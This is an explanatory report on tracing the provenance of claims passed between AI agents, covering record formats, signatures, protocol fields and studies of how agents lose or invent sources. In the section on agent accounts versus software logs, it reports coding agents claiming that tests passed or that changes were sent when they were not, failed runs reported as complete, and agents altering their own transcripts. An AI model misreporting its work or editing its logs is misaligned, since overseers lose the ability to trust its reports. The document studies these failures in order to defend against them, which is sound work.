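Most of the computation in two-way entailment comes from the number of pairs. A thousand claims form 499,500 pairs, and testing each in both directions would take 999,000 runs of the entailment model. If embeddings first pick the five closest matches for each claim, the model needs at most 10,000 runs, but it will not test any duplicate that the embeddings missed.

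Guan's whole system costs about eight times as much as asking a model directly for a summary, and takes 75 seconds instead of 10. Most of the extra cost comes from extracting the claims from each article. But the exact citations cut the time people needed to check a claim from 31 seconds to 9, so the system saves time overall if a reader checks at least three claims.

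## What must travel with a claim to keep it traceable?

To keep a claim traceable, software has to attach a record of where the claim came from, what supports it and how each agent changed it. This is fairly easy when agents pass on one claim at a time, and much harder when they combine many claims into one sentence. Even a perfect record of a claim's history doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

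### The fields of the record

Seven fields cover most of what a reader needs to check a claim.

| Field | What it contains | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim identifier | A code that stays with the claim when the wording changes | A reworded claim looks like a new one |
| Exact origin | The observation, document or inference where the claim began | Nobody can check the claim, and two reports from one source look independent |
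| Supporting passage | The words or data that support the claim | A citation leads to a real document that never made the claim |
| Support status | Whether the claim is confirmed, disputed or unverified | A rumour reads like a fact |
| Changed by | The agent or person responsible for each version | Nobody can find the agent that keeps dropping hedges |
| Kind of change | Quoted, reworded, merged or inferred | A guess passes for a report |
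| Time | When the source appeared and when each change happened | An old claim looks like news |

A claim's recorded origin has to identify a particular version of the source, because sources change. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) describes a reader who quotes a fact from an online article before the author changes the article. Anyone who follows the link later will see text that doesn't match the quotation, although neither person did anything wrong. Saving the quoted passage along with the link avoids most of this problem.

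The support status would have helped most with the manufacturer's rumour, in which agent B turned "may close" into "will close" without new evidence. Software could enforce a simple rule that a claim's status can improve only when someone adds a new supporting passage. B might still have dropped the "may", but the sentence would have reached the supplier database marked as unverified. The rule wouldn't test the quality of the new passage, so B could get around it by citing something irrelevant.

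Cao and Dou built a smaller working record. It contains the claim's text, support status, source, evidence and a history of the agents that handled it, all in JSON, a standard text format for labelled data. Each agent receives this record and writes out the fields again for the next one. It would be safer for ordinary software to copy the fields that haven't changed, since a model that retypes a source can also mistype it. (How well agents preserve such records is the subject of the next section.)

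### A record for a short chain

Suppose agent A finds the forum post about the valve supplier and a notice on the supplier's website. Agent B combines them in its briefing, and agent C draws a conclusion from the briefing.

| Identifier | Text | Made from | Change | Support | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plant.1 | "Hearing they might shut the plant in spring" | Forum post of 11 January | Quoted by A | Unverified | 12 January, 09:00 |
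| delivery.1 | "From 1 February, delivery will take ten weeks" | Supplier's notice of 10 January | Quoted by A | Confirmed by the supplier | 12 January, 09:05 |
| plant.2 | The supplier may close its plant in spring. | plant.1 | Reworded by B | Unverified | 12 January, 11:00 |
| outlook.1 | The supplier may close its plant in spring, and delivery will take ten weeks from February. | plant.2 and delivery.1 | Merged by B | First half unverified, second half confirmed | 12 January, 11:01 |
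| risk.1 | The company could run short of valves this spring. | outlook.1 | Inferred by C | Inference, not checked | 13 January, 08:30 |

Only the first two rows name outside sources, and their quotations are the supporting passages. For the other rows, software finds the origin by following the "made from" column backwards. When an agent rewords a claim, the number after the dot changes but the name before it stays the same. The merged sentence gets a new name because it contains more than either of its parts.

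If a manager asks A a week later whether the plant will close, A will find outlook.1 in the database. Its record leads back to plant.1, which A itself copied from the forum, so the database entry adds no evidence of a closure. The merged sentence has two origins, but the supplier's notice supports only the half about delivery times. An agent that counted origins for the whole sentence would wrongly conclude that two sources had reported the closure.

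The record can also be traced forwards. If the supplier convincingly denies the rumour, software can look up everything derived from plant.1 and find plant.2, outlook.1 and risk.1. C's conclusion then needs rechecking, but it may still hold, because ten-week deliveries could cause a shortage even without a closure.

### A standard vocabulary

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance records. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or a program. The word "agent" is therefore broader in PROV than elsewhere in this field.

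PROV connects these types with named relations. B's merging step would look like this:

- The activity "write briefing" *used* the entities plant.2 and delivery.1.
- The entity outlook.1 *was generated by* "write briefing".
- outlook.1 *was derived from* plant.2 and delivery.1.
- "Write briefing" *was associated with* agent B.
- B *acted on behalf of* the manufacturer.

The difference between the first and third relations matters a great deal for summaries. Moreau and Missier point out that an artist may mix some paint and never put it on the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, B may read thirty claims and write a sentence that depends on two of them. Software can easily log what B read, because the text had to enter B's context, but that log doesn't show which claims the sentence depends on. PROV leaves that decision to whoever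 writes the record.

PROV has standard labels for some kinds of derivation. "Quotation" fits A's copied passages and "revision" fits B's rewording. It has no standard label for a merger or an inference, but developers can add their own. A third label, "primary source", applies to something produced by someone with direct experience and knowledge of the topic. The forum post would qualify only if its author had both, and nobody can tell because the author is anonymous. Moreau and Missier note that a source can be primary for one thing and not for another. The post is good direct evidence that a rumour exists, even if it turns out to be poor evidence about the plant.

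In PROV, a group of provenance statements can itself be an entity, called a bundle, so a record can show who wrote it. If B wrote the entry stating that outlook.1 depends on only two claims, a reader may want to know that this was B's own account and not something the software observed.

The main advantage of a shared vocabulary is that records from different organisations can be linked. In Gil and Miles's example, a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She follows the records from the article to the chart, then to figures that a chart company grouped by region, and finally to a government dataset. The newspaper, the company and the government each kept part of the record under their own identifiers. Agents with different owners would need the same arrangement.

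### Extending the vocabulary to AI agents

PROV is too general to distinguish a model's prompt from any other document. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types for AI agents, the tools they run, model calls, prompts and responses. The record of each call also includes the model used and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies.

The system was designed with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. Sensors measure each layer as the printer builds it, a physics model simulates several options for the next layer, and an agent based on GPT-4o chooses among them. The agent takes its earlier choices into account, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one bad decision could affect many later ones. An engineer who finds a defect can use the system's record to find which data led to a decision, where a wrong value first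 appeared and which later layers it affected.

Most of the recording is automatic. A programmer adds one line above a tool's code and sends model calls through a wrapper, and the software then stores the inputs, outputs and links between them. This is much more reliable than asking the agent to describe its own work. But the evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

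PROV-AGENT would help less with the manufacturer's briefing, because it normally records whole prompts and whole responses. A graph of B's work would link the briefing to a prompt that contained everything B had read. To link the twelfth sentence to a particular message, developers would have to split both texts into claims and record each claim as a separate entity.

### Auditing a change of mind

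A message log also leaves out what the receiver did with each message. It can show that B sent C a briefing at 11:01, but not that C went from having no view about the plant to treating its closure as settled. Li and colleagues propose recording these changes and checking each one before it takes effect. They use "beliefs" as an engineering term for an agent's stored commitments, without claiming that language models believe things as people do.

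Each belief in their system has a strength, a level of uncertainty, a trail of evidence, a rating for the reliability of its source and a score for how vulnerable it is to manipulation. A change goes through three stages:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads the incoming message and extracts the claim, the supporting passages and the suggested change in belief.
2. **Verify.** Software checks the sender, time, signatures and source. It traces the evidence back to its origins, and treats several sources with the same origin as one.
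3. **Commit.** The software accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for further checks or rejects it, and records the decision.

If C tried to store the closure as a fact, the second stage would trace it to a single forum post, and the third would probably hold the change. This check happens before C writes to the database, whereas an ordinary log would let somebody find the mistake afterwards.

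The largest change that the software allows is

$$B = \eta\,Q\,(1-u)(1-r)$$

Here *Q* is the quality of the evidence from 0 to 1, *u* is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, and *r* measures signs of undue influence in the message, such as urgency or unsupported repetition. η (eta) sets the scale. Suppose η is 1 and *u* is 0.2. A notice from the supplier with *Q* at 0.9 and *r* at 0 could change the strength of a belief by up to 0.72. A rumour with *Q* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5 could change it by at most 0.08. Ten such rumours could still change it by up to 0.8 in total, so the system also compares the total change with the total evidence.

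The factor (1 − *u*) seems backwards, because new evidence should normally have the most effect on an agent that is unsure. If an agent knows almost nothing about the plant and *u* is 0.9, even the supplier's notice can change its belief by only 0.09.

Li and colleagues also tested a prototype. An agent based on GPT-4o mini faced 240 attempts over four rounds to make it store a conclusion that the evidence didn't justify. Some attempts repeated a claim from one origin, and others changed a trusted source's claim a little at a time. The agent alone accepted 74 of the unjustified changes. The full system accepted none, and it let through all 219 legitimate changes that the agent had approved.

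That result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the system works, because the researchers built the attacks around the weaknesses it checks for. When they removed both the check for shared origins and the check on total change, the system accepted 74, as many as with no defence. They removed the two together, so the test doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### When summaries merge many claims

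Merging makes the number of origins grow very quickly. If every summary sentence combines five claims, and each of those combines five others, a sentence after four levels can have

$$5^4 = 625$$

origins. This is an upper limit, since many of the 625 paths may lead to the same document, and in a network full of echoes they might all lead to one forum post. But software can discover this only if it can still trace the paths.

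The problem gets far worse if the software records everything an agent read instead of only the claims its sentence depends on. Suppose each agent reads 30 claims for every sentence it writes and relies on five of them. If the software lists all 30 as sources, a reader who traces a sentence back four levels has to search 810,000 paths (30⁴) to find the 625 (5⁴) that matter.

The simplest approach is to attach every origin to the sentence. The receiver can then check the claim without access to anyone else's records, and compare its origins with those of another claim. But the lists of origins can make a summary too long to be useful. At 40 tokens per origin, a sentence with 625 origins would need 25,000 tokens to list them, and a briefing of thirty such sentences would need 750,000.

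The second approach is to store the whole graph in a database and attach only a reference to it. The full history of the sentence contains 781 records (the sentence itself, 155 intermediate claims and 625 origins), but the message carries one short code. Each new merger adds just one record and five links, however much history lies behind them. But the receiver needs permission to read the database, and a reference to another company's private records is nearly useless without it. The database also has to outlast every claim that refers to it.

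An agent could instead keep only the decisive sources, those the claim would fail without. This works well when one source supports a specific figure and the others supply background, but badly when sources confirm one another. If five drivers independently report that a bridge has closed, the claim would survive the loss of any one report, so an agent that tests the reports one at a time would judge none of them decisive and discard all five. Dropping sources can also hide a shared origin. If two briefings rely partly on the forum post but only one lists it, they will look independent, and a retraction of the post will reach only the one that lists it.

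A reference to the full graph therefore seems the best way to keep a claim traceable within a single organisation. The message can also carry the facts a reader needs immediately, such as support status, the number of separate origins and the most important source or two. When a claim leaves the organisation, the software could send a list of distinct origins instead of the private reference. It could also attach a MinHash signature of that list, the same kind of short code used to estimate how many words two texts share. Two agents could then compare signatures to estimate how far their sources overlap, without exchanging the complete lists.

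The label "merged" is also too vague to determine the new claim's support status. If five independent sources make the same statement, the merged claim is better supported than it would be by any one of them. If the merged claim joins five different statements, it is true only if all five are true. If those statements are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the merged claim has a 59% chance. The record should therefore show whether the merge combined support for one statement or joined different statements.

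### What signatures and hashes prove

A provenance record is of little use if anyone can edit it without being detected, which digital signatures and hashes help to prevent. To sign a record, an agent's software combines it with a private key, a secret number that belongs to the agent or its owner. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

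Hashes can also link records. Suppose plant.2 contains the hash of plant.1, and outlook.1 contains the hashes of plant.2 and delivery.1. If somebody later changes "might" to "will" in plant.1, its hash no longer matches the one in plant.2. Somebody who controlled the whole database could recalculate all the hashes, but could not forge A's and B's signatures without their keys.

None of this proves that a claim is true or that a rewording is faithful. A can validly sign an accurate copy of a rumour. If B writes "The supplier will close its plant", links it to plant.1 and signs it, every check will succeed even though B dropped the hedge. The signatures still make the error easy to trace, because both versions are fixed and B can't deny having written the second.

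Signed records have other gaps. B can leave a source out of its record, and the hashes of the remaining sources will still match. The signer enters the time in a record, so readers can't verify it unless an independent service adds its own timestamp. If hostile text in B's context leads B to write something false, B's software will still sign it.

In Li and colleagues' test, checking who sent a claim clearly helped but could not replace checking the claim itself. A defence that relied on a list of verified origins let through 24 of the 240 unjustified changes, compared with 74 failures without any defence. A more elaborate classifier let through 20, all of them cases in which a trusted source's claims shifted gradually.

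### Cost, privacy and false authority

A full record can easily be longer than the claim it describes. At 100 tokens each, records for thirty claims would take 3,000 tokens, more than a subagent's typical summary. But the model rarely needs all seven fields. Software can keep the record outside the context and show the model a short label such as "unverified, one origin, forum post". At 10 tokens each, thirty labels take 300 tokens, and the agent can request the full record when a decision depends on it.

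Records can also expose people. If an employee reports a safety problem in confidence, recording the exact origin of the claim would reveal who reported it. Replacing the name with a random code such as "source 17" lets other agents recognise that two claims came from the same person without learning the name. Hashing the name is not safe, because anyone with a staff list could hash every name and look for a match. Even a random code can identify its owner over time, for example if claims from source 17 show knowledge of both the payroll and one particular laboratory.

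Naming an organisation instead of a person is another option. Moreau and Missier give the example of a student who publishes a web page for a university department, where it may matter only that the department asked for it. This protects the student, but readers cannot tell whether two reports came from one person in the department or two.

Li and colleagues' records also create a risk, because a score for how easily someone's belief can be changed would be very useful to a manipulator. Li and colleagues suggest restricting access to the records, keeping them only briefly and letting users contest them.

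The objection that a tidy record lends false authority is harder to answer. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, false claims usually reached the final result when they were labelled as official policy or as verified, and a neat list of sources and signatures might well have a similar effect. Cao and Dou count a record as complete if it passes five checks: the format is valid, the support status, source and evidence match what the agent received, and the history fits the agent's place in the chain. Every claim in their experiment lacked enough evidence to confirm or refute it, yet its record could still be 100% complete.

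Clear labelling should reduce this danger. The support status belongs next to the claim, in plain words, not at the end of a long record. "Provenance complete" is a poor label because a hurried reader could take it to mean "verified". An interface could instead show "source traced, claim not checked".

### What current protocols can carry

The two best-known agent protocols have room for a provenance record, but neither has a standard one. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard annotations cover the intended audience, the priority and the time of the last change, according to its reference. That time applies to the whole resource, so if C corrects a spelling mistake in the supplier database, an old rumour in it could look new.

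MCP also has a general-purpose field called `_meta`, where programs can put their own metadata. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that every request must already include its protocol version in this field, so developers could put provenance there too. The field can also carry trace identifiers, but these show only that A's search and B's briefing were part of the same task, not which search result supports which sentence.

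Agent2Agent (A2A) meets these requirements no better. In Google Cloud's list of its fields, each message has an identifier and a role, but the role shows only whether the message came from the client or the server in that exchange. So when B relays A's claim to C, the message identifies B's side of the conversation, not A. A message can list related tasks, but it has no standard field for a supporting passage, a support status, a kind of change or a time. A2A provides for signatures on the "agent card" in which an agent describes its abilities, but a valid signature there doesn't protect the messages the agent sends.

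A2A lets each part of a message have its own metadata, which suits provenance well. B could send its briefing as thirty parts, each with one claim and that claim's record, instead of attaching one merged list to the whole message. As with a hop limit, companies would probably have to make the record a required extension to keep each other's agents from ignoring it. The extension would also need to require agents to copy the record into anything they derive from the claim.

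## Do agents preserve provenance, and can the record be trusted?

Agents usually copy a provenance record correctly when they receive one in a fixed format, but occasional failures add up as the record passes from agent to agent. They do worse when they have to cite sources themselves, because they often cite real, relevant pages that don't support the statement. A log kept by the surrounding software is more reliable, although it shows only what an agent read, not what it relied on.

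### One claim, five agents

Cao and Dou ran the most direct test of whether agents preserve a record. They took claims from FEVER, a dataset for fact-checking against Wikipedia, and used only those that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each claim passed through five agents in a row. In one arm, each agent received only the previous agent's text. In the other, each agent received the claim in Cao and Dou's structured record and had to fill in the same fields for the next agent.

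The agents ran on five small open models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Some chains used the same model at all five stages. A mixed chain used Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, always in that order. Because a model's output varies from run to run, Cao and Dou ran each claim three times with different random seeds.

To measure the changes, they applied the two-way entailment test to each output and the original claim. An output is equivalent if each text implies the other, expanded if it implies the original but adds something, and contracted if it keeps only part. It can also contradict the original or lose it altogether. They also measured the share of factual details in the output that neither the original claim nor the evidence supports. Finally, they measured semantic drift, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two texts'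 embeddings, so 0 means no measurable change in meaning.

| Output of the fifth agent | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed chain, text only | Mixed chain, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contracted | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
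| Drifted or lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |
| Unsupported details | 31% | 2% | 59% | 3% |
| Semantic drift | 0.104 | 0.006 | 0.194 | 0.007 |

These labels are approximate. Cao and Dou tuned the entailment test on 145 outputs that a language model had labelled and a person had corrected, and they don't report the test's accuracy. But labelling errors are unlikely to explain differences this large.

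Some contradictions may be corrections rather than failures, since some of the claims may be false and a model may have known that. The arm with the record had far fewer contradictions, so the record may have prevented some corrections along with the distortions.

### Was it the record or the form?

The record included a separate field for the claim, and that field alone may explain much of the improvement. An agent can copy a single sentence into the field, but has to write something of its own when asked to summarise that sentence.

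The first three agents in the mixed chain seem to have copied the original. All their outputs were equivalent to it, with a semantic drift of 0.000, which leaves almost no room for rewording. With text only, the same three models had already changed about a fifth of the claims.

The support status may have helped too, because an agent that knows a claim is unverified has a reason not to embellish it. Cao and Dou didn't test the parts of their framework separately, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. A third arm with a claim field but no record would help settle this. If that arm did as well as the full framework, the record would still be useful for tracing claims, but developers wouldn't need it to keep the wording stable.

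The task was also much easier than agent B's briefing. Each message held one claim, and the chains had no branches, loops or mergers. The evidence field was presumably almost empty, since Cao and Dou had chosen claims that lacked evidence. Ordinary software could have passed on these claims and records without errors. The results are encouraging for relaying single claims, but they show little about how well an agent would preserve records when combining thirty claims into a summary. Larger models would probably copy the fields more reliably than these small ones did.

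### How small losses add up

In the mixed chain, Qwen and Gemma kept a complete record in 100% of their outputs, Granite in 99.93%, Llama in 99.67% and Mistral in 64.60%. Mistral preserved the meaning of the claim in 95.80% of cases, so it damaged the record much more often than the claim.

Cao and Dou compare each agent's record with the one that agent received, so an agent that faithfully copies a damaged record can pass. The final figure of 99.93% therefore doesn't show how many chains kept the full record at every stage. Mistral kept it in 64.60% of cases, so at most 64.60% of the mixed chains can have kept it throughout. If no two failures occurred in the same chain, failures across all stages would affect 35.80% of chains, so at least 64.20% must have kept the full record.

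The range is wider for chains that used one model throughout. At each stage, between 84% and 94% of outputs had a complete record. The share of chains that kept the record from start to finish could therefore be anywhere from about 52%, if no chain failed at more than one stage, to about 84%, if the same chains failed each time.

The same arithmetic applies to better models. If each agent preserves 95% of records and failures are independent, only about 60% of records will survive ten agents. This is another reason to let software copy the unchanged fields.

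### Invented sources and unsupported citations

Most agents don't carry a structured provenance record, so readers can trace a claim only through its citations. The simplest failure is a citation to something that doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked links from ten systems. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so the pages had probably never existed.

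Research agents, which search in many steps and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with a simpler search function. However, the comparison included only two research agents, and Google's invented 13.3% of its links while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. How a system handles its sources may therefore matter more than whether it is a research agent.

These ten systems date from 2025 or earlier. Invented links are also fairly easy to catch. When Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

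Language models still often invent references to papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found a fabricated reference in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. The five newest models, all from 2026, made up the reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every detail right in 31.8%. Models often gave the right first author but made up the co-authors, which could easily mislead a reader who recognises the first author.

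A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the statement it is cited for. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the cited page supported the statement in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases.

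More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and were relevant, so a quick check would have missed the decline.

The strict scoring probably made the results look somewhat worse than they were. If a paragraph had one citation at the end, the researchers tested that source against every uncited sentence before it, and they counted uncertain cases as unsupported. Still, human reviewers have found similar problems. For the European Broadcasting Union's 2025 study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers. According to DW, one of the 22 broadcasters involved, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems.

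Some agents may cite badly because they see too little of each source. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), showing a small research agent more of each page raised the share of supported citations from 45% to 58%.

### Where a team loses its sources

A wrong citation in a finished report doesn't show which agent made the mistake. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) identifies the agent by comparing each agent's sentences only with the material that agent had received. If an agent accurately passed on an error from an earlier agent, the paper attributes the error to the earlier agent.

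One study examined three open-source research systems in which searchers collect text from the web, researchers write notes on it, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In the final reports, citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model.

Agents made few mistakes when they worked on one document at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8% of extracts from single pages had a problem, compared with 62% of summaries of all the pages found by a search and 71% of the researcher agents' notes. Much of the provenance therefore seems to get lost when agents combine sources, though AI-Q's researcher agents also ran on a weaker model than its orchestrator.

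The orchestrator introduced about 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Roughly 70% of the orchestrator's errors were in citations, such as leaving out a source named in the notes, and the rest were invented content. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited another agent's notes by number instead of the original document. A reader who followed such a citation would reach the system's own notes, much as agent A found the rumour in the company's database.

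Hirsch and colleagues separately tested two simple fixes on AI-Q: telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and giving it the original extracts in place of the researchers' notes. Each raised the share of properly supported sentences from about 65% to 70%. These figures come from 50 questions and have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so the gain is promising but uncertain. The error labels are also imperfect, since the automatic method agreed with human judges on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

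### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond fabrication* that when a number in an agent's report has no support, the agent has more often taken it from the wrong place in its files than made it up. They examined papers that nine AI agents, including several 2026 models, had written about their own experiments, and checked 256 numbers by hand against the agents' files. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated that this was true of about four in five unsupported numbers.

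One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57. The only 1.57 in the agent's files was a time in seconds. A check that only searched the files for the number would have approved it. Such a check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that checks whether the words around a number in the paper match the labels around it in the files, and whether slightly different numbers would match equally well. The program approved 85 of the labelled numbers, and 78 of those were correct. However, it approves only about a third of the numbers that people can trace. Most of the numbers it rejected were also traceable, so "not verified" does not mean "false".

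Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human judges, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers. But it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. In a set of claims not used for tuning, the two methods agreed on 52 numbers, of which 51 were traceable. It would be sensible to accept the numbers both methods approve and have a person check the rest.

Newer agents don't all keep better track of their numbers. The program could trace 76% and 63% of the numbers from the two OpenAI agents, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven. It could trace 14% of the numbers in papers written by Claude Opus 5.5, although the benchmark's own judge, which looked at only a few headline numbers in each paper, had rated their integrity highly.

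### Citing a source without using it

Even a citation that supports a claim may not show where the agent got the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer depended on the source. A model can write an answer from its training and then cite a page that happens to agree.

A provenance record can look complete but be wrong if an agent cites a source it didn't use. Suppose agent A reports a rumoured plant closure from a forum post, and agent B takes the claim from A's message but cites a trade magazine that mentions the same rumour. If somebody later disproves the forum post and searches for everything derived from it, they won't find B's sentence.

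*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested how easily a citation moves to the wrong source. A small model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers copied four words of the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode.

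The citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% of cases on a fourth set based on other web pages. Three related models, trained with rewards for correct answers, did about the same or slightly worse, which makes sense because the rewards didn't depend on the citations.

Khan and Bhuyan's test shows that a small model's citation can depend on matching words more than on the source of the answer. Their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions goes too far, because they measured how often a model cites the wrong passage after four words are added to it, not how often it cites unfaithfully when the passages are unaltered. The added words could also make the wrong passage appear to support the answer.

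### The agent's account and the software's log

A citation is the agent's own account of where a claim came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* treats such accounts as the weakest kind of provenance, below links that software records during the run and links that someone infers afterwards.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares coding agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. The reports referred to only about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is ordinary brevity, since the median session had 59 actions.

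False reports are more worrying. One agent wrote "All tests pass", but the log showed that it had searched the test files without running any tests. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of a project, although the log contained no such command. When agents departed from their plan, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work they had done.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported each statement. The model was too lenient and agreed poorly with their own reading of 99 examples, so they drew no conclusion from its results about how common false reports are. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports on runs that had definitely failed. Of 849 such runs with ten models, 641 (75.5%) still ended with a message that the work was complete.

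A software log avoids this problem because it records each tool call as it happens, whatever the agent writes later. The log is trustworthy only if the agent can't edit it, and Wijk and colleagues found that some of the OpenAI agents had altered small parts of their own transcripts. Software should therefore write the log somewhere the agents can't access. It should also protect the log against later changes by people, but *From Agent Traces to Trust* found that hardly any systems report doing so.

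A claim can be false even when the log behind it is complete. *HydroMind* (2026) had one model study the same four questions about water flow under three setups. With general tools, 30% of its claims failed a recheck. The failure rate fell to 20% when the software recorded the code and settings behind every claim, and to 5% when the agent also had to decide in advance what would count as a finding. The three setups produced 84 claims in total, so the first drop amounts to about three claims and could be chance. But the pattern is plausible, because a record of how an agent got a result doesn't stop it from mistaking random variation for a discovery.

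### What the log leaves out

A log can record an action without enough detail to check it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an entry that shows an agent queried a database, but not the query or the results. If agent A's search of the supplier database were logged this way, nobody could tell from the log whether A had seen the rumour.

A more detailed log would still show what an agent read but not what it relied on. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that records how an agent's model calls and tools connect, explicitly does not claim that these links show what caused an output.

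One way to find out what B relied on is to remove a message from its context, run B again and see whether the briefing changes. A model's output varies between runs anyway, so each message has to be tested several times. Testing each of thirty messages ten times would take 300 runs for one briefing. Like the test for decisive sources, this one fails when two messages contain the same news.

Software can instead guess the source by comparing texts. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng et al., 2026) matches each sentence of an agent's answer to the most similar passage in its context. In a test on ten questions in Chinese, this method correctly identified whether a sentence came from the user, the web or the model's own knowledge in 66% to 79% of cases. Identifying the right one of thirty similar messages would be harder. A close match shows only that the texts are alike, so the method can credit a source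 the agent didn't use, just as an agent can cite a page it didn't use.

The log can still be used to rule out sources. If B cites a message that never entered its context, the citation can't show where B got the claim. If the message did enter its context, software can at least check whether the message supports B's sentence. A's message said that the plant might close, so B's "will close" would fail that check, whether or not B relied on the message.

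## Which team structures and outside checks break a loop?

Agents are less likely to mistake repetition for confirmation if they write down their own answers before they talk, and if somebody checks important claims at the source instead of asking another agent. The best protection is a program that tests a claim regardless of how many agents believe it, but such programs exist mainly for mathematics and software.

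### Answers before discussion

Suppose five agents each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they answer separately and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they answer in turn and the other four follow the first, their unanimous vote looks more convincing but is right only 70% of the time.

Developers can keep the answers separate with a simple procedure:

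1. Each agent receives the question and the evidence, but none of the other agents' answers.
2. Each agent submits an answer with its reasons and sources, and software saves it where the agents can't change it.
3. The software shows everyone all the answers at once.
4. The agents discuss them. An agent that changes its answer has to name the fact or argument that changed it.

If five agents start with a 3 to 2 vote and end at 5 to 0 without anyone naming a new fact or argument, the team's evidence is still only three answers against two. The agents' reasons and sources matter because one agent may hold the decisive fact, as in the hidden-profile tests, and a vote alone would not reveal it.

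Groups of agents seem to agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used records of people discussing a logic puzzle. The researchers gave each agent one participant's answer from before the discussion, then had the agents discuss the puzzle in the same groups. The agent groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups. One possible reason is that about a fifth of the people stayed silent, compared with 0.2% of the agents, but the gap also appeared in a comparison of 45 groups without silent members.

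Copies of one model may make the same errors even when they answer separately. In several separate runs of a writing workshop, Anthropic's agents gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject and agents in different runs couldn't have copied one another. Using different models, or giving the agents different sources, should make their first answers more independent.

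### When a team settles too early

A team can also separate its agents while they look for ideas and bring them together to check the results. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tested this on 23 research-level mathematics problems with GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and an organisation that worked in phases solved 18 (78%).

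Lattimer and colleagues draw on research about groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts and agree too soon. They found that agents working together often settle on one line of reasoning, which the researchers call an idea basin, and stick with it. Their phased system explores alternatives and then has a team check each promising answer.

We can't tell from the three totals whether the exploration or the checking produced the gain, because the phased system included both. Each probably needs the other, since a good check can only approve solutions that someone has proposed, and a wide search produces more wrong answers to reject. The numbers are also small enough that the five-problem gain from the team of four to the phased system could be partly luck, though the difference between 8 and 18 problems is too large to put down to chance.

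*Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) provides separate evidence for the exploration half. The method periodically splits an agent into parallel copies, which keep all the files but start with an empty conversation. After a fixed period, the agent continues from the copy with the highest score. Across 13 long research and engineering tasks, the method scored 66% higher than a single run and 44% higher than the best of several separate runs, with the same amount of computing.

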